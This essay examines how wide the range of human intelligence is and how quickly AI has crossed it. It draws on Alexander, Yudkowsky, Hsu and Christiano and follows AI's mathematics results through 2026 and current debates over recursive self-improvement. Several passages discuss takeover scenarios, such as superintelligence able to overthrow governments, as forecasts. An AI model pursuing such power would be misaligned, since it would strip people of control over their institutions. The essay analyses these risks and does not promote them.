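
Alexander mainly answers the feeling that the range can't be this wide with an analogy to whales. Most of the variation in size among animals is variation among whales. He says that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium differs from an elephant. Once evolution found a way of life in which enormous size was possible and useful, whales quickly evolved to be larger, and humans may be to brainpower what whales are to size. The analogy shows that a range can sound absurd and still be real, but it works only if size is compared by absolute difference, because the ratio between the two whales is small and the ratio between the elephant and the bacterium is enormous.

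He also cites the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. Alexander converts this to an IQ of about 1,000, although at the usual 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600.

A simple model shows where numbers like this come from. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants each add the same small amount to intelligence, and each person has a 50% chance of having each one. The average person has 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. The model's weak point is its assumption that the effects keep adding up far beyond anyone who has ever lived. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so the same reasoning would allow a man nearly nine metres tall, who could hardly stand up.

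Alexander suggests that if evolution changed chimps on the scale Hsu estimates, there would be room for enormous differences among humans. Hsu's estimate seems to support the opposite conclusion. IQs from 55 to 160 span seven standard deviations. If chimps are a hundred standard deviations below the human average, the human range is a small fraction of the distance from chimp to human, as in Yudkowsky's diagram. Hsu's estimate supports Alexander's suggestion only if the spread of intelligence also grew greatly as the average rose.

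### What a wide range would mean for AI

If the human range is wide, AI that improves steadily will take a long time to cross it in common sense, scientific planning and political skill, as it did in chess. Alexander considers this good news. The bad news is that evolution would have had to produce this vast range in a very short time, which suggests intelligence is easy to scale up once a certain level of general intelligence exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made much bigger by adding more hydrogen.

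The bad news could cancel out the good, because the crossing time depends on both the pace of progress and the width of the range.

Alexander had doubts about the comparison, because a hydrogen bomb scales easily, while building a better chess program or self-driving car still took a lot of work in 2017. Chess was a little more like the bomb than he allowed, since extra computing power did make programs stronger, though with diminishing returns. He thought that AI might start to scale easily after reaching some critical mass, or that the whole idea might be "totally on the wrong track". He kept the idea because he had trouble thinking of any other reason for the human range to be so large. At least in chess and Go, years of practice also widen the range, and this doesn't require enormous differences between human brains.

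## What language models have shown about the crossing and about takeoff

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had misjudged how long AI would take to cross the human range. The evidence came from language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and can also answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Someone on X had written that the last few years had proved the chart with the village idiot next to Einstein completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism".

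He also defended himself, writing that the stretch in question took up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered against him on the subject, apparently one with Christiano about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

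Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, posted the reply on the forum LessWrong. He had long considered the claim Yudkowsky's most obvious mistake about AI. One reader was puzzled because the 2008 essay seemed to be about the vast space above Einstein, and nothing AI had done since had any bearing on that. Shlegeris agreed and apologised for reading the concession as one about time. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that his first reading had been correct. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and hadn't thought the space above Einstein was at issue.

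The word "apparently" means that Yudkowsky's concession is about the performance scale. He can still hold that human brains are nearly identical in design, but he no longer infers from this that AI would cross the human range in about a month.

### How long the crossing has taken

Seven percent of 75 years is 5.25 years. Counting back from 2025, that reaches 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, so the figure is a generous upper limit. But it is a share of the time, not of the distance, as Yudkowsky called it. The two are the same only if AI improved at a steady pace for 75 years. Developers used far more computing power at the end than at the beginning, so the last 7% of the time probably covered much more than 7% of the distance.

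The table shows the time from three possible starting points to early December 2026. One is GPT-4, included for readers who think AI reached the village idiot's level earlier than Yudkowsky said.

| Starting point | Released | Years so far | Compared with one month | Compared with chess (49 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.7 | 45 times as long | 1/13 as long |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.6 | 31 times as long | 1/19 as long |
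| o1 (first version) | September 2024 | 2.2 | 27 times as long | 1/22 as long |

The crossing has taken more than two years by Yudkowsky's dating, and it isn't over in the many fields where the best people are still ahead. That is over 800 times as long as the single day in Alexander's example and about thirty times as long as the month in Yudkowsky's published chapter, but only about a twentieth of the time chess programs took. People who expected a leap were far off, and so were people who expected the crossing to take as long as it did in chess.

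Yudkowsky's older statements about speed are harder to judge. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was describing a jump to something far smarter than anything else around, which has not happened yet. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a broader range to him, in which the whole process might take anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. But a participant in the 2025 discussion who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

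### Mathematics and physical tasks

Mathematics has the clearest record of AI progress of any intellectual field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how quickly the complaints about models changed. In 2023 the complaint was that they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it was that they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the lowest score that earned a gold medal.

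In 2026 models began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though in some cases perhaps only because nobody had tried or because a similar solution was already in print. By October, according to Patel, an AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems. The same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

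The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which passed 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

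Language models took about two years to go from failing at school competitions to helping prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, or a little over three years counting from their failures at addition. This is the fastest crossing on record for a demanding intellectual skill, but both its starting point and its endpoint are open to dispute.

Most adults would also do badly in a high-school mathematics competition, so the models of 2024 were not at the bottom of the human range. Programs were doing mathematics long before language models existed: in 1956, Logic Theorist proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. If we count from 1956, AI's progress in mathematics took seventy years. Similarly, the four hours AlphaZero needed for chess followed sixty years of work on chess programs.

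Great mathematicians do more than prove theorems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. That is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that AI is useful, but Patel thereby concedes Ord's point about the human range, because founding a field is the sort of achievement that Yudkowsky's "Einstein" stands for.

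AI is far behind at physical tasks. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a forecast by Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This was still a forecast in the month when AI helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. The village idiot can already fold laundry at that speed, so AI had not clearly reached even the bottom of the human range at this task. A single date for "human-level AI" would have to average over mathematics and physical tasks.

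### Why it took years

The 2025 discussion produced several explanations for the slow crossing. The simplest is the one Alexander leaned towards in 2017, that the human range is wide. The crossing in mathematics was relatively quick, but developers were putting money and computing power into language models at a rate that chess programmers never saw. It still took over two years, so the range may be very wide.

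Other participants attributed AI's long stay in the human range to the way language models learn. A model trained to continue human text picks up roughly human abilities very quickly, because the internet is full of ordinary people's writing. Getting from there to expert level is slow, because experts write down much less and seldom record the thinking that led to their results. If this shortage of good data is the cause, an AI that learned in some other way might not stay in the human range at all.

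One objection was that progress should have flattened if models rose quickly to human level and then slowed, but nobody can find the slowdown. The length of the tasks models can complete, for example, kept growing at least as fast after 2023 as before. The reply was that the fast rise happens within a single training run, which takes a model from nothing to roughly human level in months, whereas each further step needs new research by people. The two sides mostly agreed about the rate of progress and disagreed about which period to look at.

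The Riemann proof appeared in no human text, so it rules out the crudest version of the imitation theory, on which a model can never do better than the people it learned from. The proof fits a milder version quite well, because where a computer can check the answers, developers can train a model on its own successful attempts, without examples from experts. This would explain why AI crossed the human range so quickly in proving theorems and is so far behind in choosing which questions to ask, where no program can check the answer.

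A third group thought that models make up for weak reasoning with vast knowledge, including knowledge of how people usually solve problems. Performance improves more slowly with added knowledge than with added intelligence, so a system that improves mainly by learning more facts and methods will spend a long time within the human range of ability. Yudkowsky could then still be right that small differences between brains separate idiots from geniuses, even if language models take longer to cross that range because they rely on gaining knowledge.

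The best evidence for this is how much text models need for training. A person encounters about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of language by adulthood, according to an estimate from the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much. Counting sights and sounds would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions, but people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the extra input doesn't seem to be what makes people intelligent.

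Size may account for part of the gap, though. Larger models learn more from the same data, and the same estimate puts the brain at 100 trillion connections, compared with roughly 5 trillion adjustable numbers in a leading model. For game-playing programs, developers have also had little reason to reduce the data needed, since a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. One commenter asked whether intelligence might just be a large stock of knowledge about how to solve problems, in which case the models' knowledge would not be hiding weak reasoning.

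The last explanation is that language models are not the kind of AI that Yudkowsky's claim was about. If they lack something essential to human thought, their slow progress is little evidence about an AI that has it, and the old diagram may still prove accurate when somebody builds one. This could be right, but it means that no result from an existing system could count against the claim. Yudkowsky's distinction between accomplishments and whatever in a mind generates them protects the claim in the same way.

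Its critics also doubted that a new kind of AI would arrive all at once. They expected the first versions to be inefficient and developers to combine them with language models, which would make the jump more gradual. Its defenders compared language models to the Go programs that played respectably until AlphaGo's better method overtook them. On that analogy, though, language models would do a large share of human work before the new method arrived.

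The best test of these explanations would be a powerful general system that learned without human text. If it also took years to get from the level of the worst humans to that of the best, the human range is wide. If it crossed the range quickly, imitation was what slowed language models down. AlphaZero, the closest example so far, crossed it quickly, but only in board games. To test the role of knowledge, researchers could give people and models a subject that is new to both and count how many examples each needs to learn it. If models caught up with people on that measure and still improved only gradually in everything else, knowledge could not be the explanation.

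### From the crossing to takeoff

Before 2017, in an essay about OpenAI's plan to share its AI openly, Alexander described a sudden takeoff in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it took years to get there from failing at addition. The approach to this level was not sudden in Alexander's sense, but takeoff is mostly about what happens after AI reaches it.

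His 2022 account of the debate gives another example of how steady progress can feel like an explosion. An AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The AI takes about six years to reach 66, then crosses nearly the whole human range in the seventh. A quick crossing can therefore follow years of unimpressive results, and even if the crossing takes a few years, AI could have an enormous lead a few years later.

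In the same piece, Alexander backed away from part of his 2017 argument. He had compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb because evolution got from chimps to humans so quickly. Christiano answered that evolution had hardly been selecting chimps for technology or science, so it had never tried some easy improvements. AI companies always care about useful abilities, he argued, so they will make such improvements along the way. Alexander wrote that Christiano had convinced him not to put too much weight on the comparison with chimps. If Christiano is right, the rapid evolution of humans is also weaker evidence that AI will become easy to scale up at some critical point.

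Christiano prefers to measure takeoff by its effect on the economy. He calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year, while doubling in four years takes 19% a year. He argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology usually comes first and is already valuable, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself should change the economy a good deal before AI that is great at it arrives.

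A crossing of several years doesn't settle whether takeoff is fast or slow, because Christiano's test measures economic output rather than ability. At its usual rate, the world economy grows by only about 7% in 2.6 years, the time since GPT-4o. AI could cross the human range over several years with little effect on output, which could then double within a year. By that test, takeoff would be fast. It would be slow if businesses spent the next decade working out how to use what AI can already do.

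Yudkowsky never expected the intermediate boom. In the debate published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. He argued that regulation and bureaucracy hold back the economic effects of AI until some system is capable enough to get around them. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of a year. His argument is plausible for medicine and self-driving cars, but much less so for software, which companies can start using the day it is ready.

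A participant in the 2025 discussion raised a problem for the view that language models had vindicated the gradualists. The world has not yet changed very much, so if takeoff has already begun and will be over within a few years, it is the kind Christiano would call fast. Christiano now takes that possibility seriously. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that unless development slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. For a four-year doubling to finish by then, world output in 2027 would have to be twice what it was in 2023, which will not happen.

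### The disagreement in November 2026

People who follow AI closely now disagree mainly about what happens when AI does AI research, a question that could not be tested with the game records. Until recently, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

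He changed his mind largely because of mathematics. He thinks AI research suits current models even better, because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can find out by trying it. It needs new theories much less than mathematicians do. He also cites signs that the process has started. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

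Erdil is not convinced that this leads to an explosion. In the conversation Patel published, he says the disagreement is about whether better software is enough. If the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, better AIs would use those resources more efficiently to build even better AIs. This loop might produce ten years of progress in six months, or it might stall early because experiments need chips however clever the researcher is. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at up to about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argued the other side, puts the chance above 50%.

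Erdil has been too cautious before. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he says he had expected models to take about twice as long to reach gold-medal level at the mathematics Olympiad. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, whereas his doubts now concern a field where testing an idea can take weeks on thousands of chips. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes to the sceptics that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, which is why they can't simply take over all office work.

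The two sides' forecasts for 2027 differ enough to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects the laundry-folding robots and AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam.
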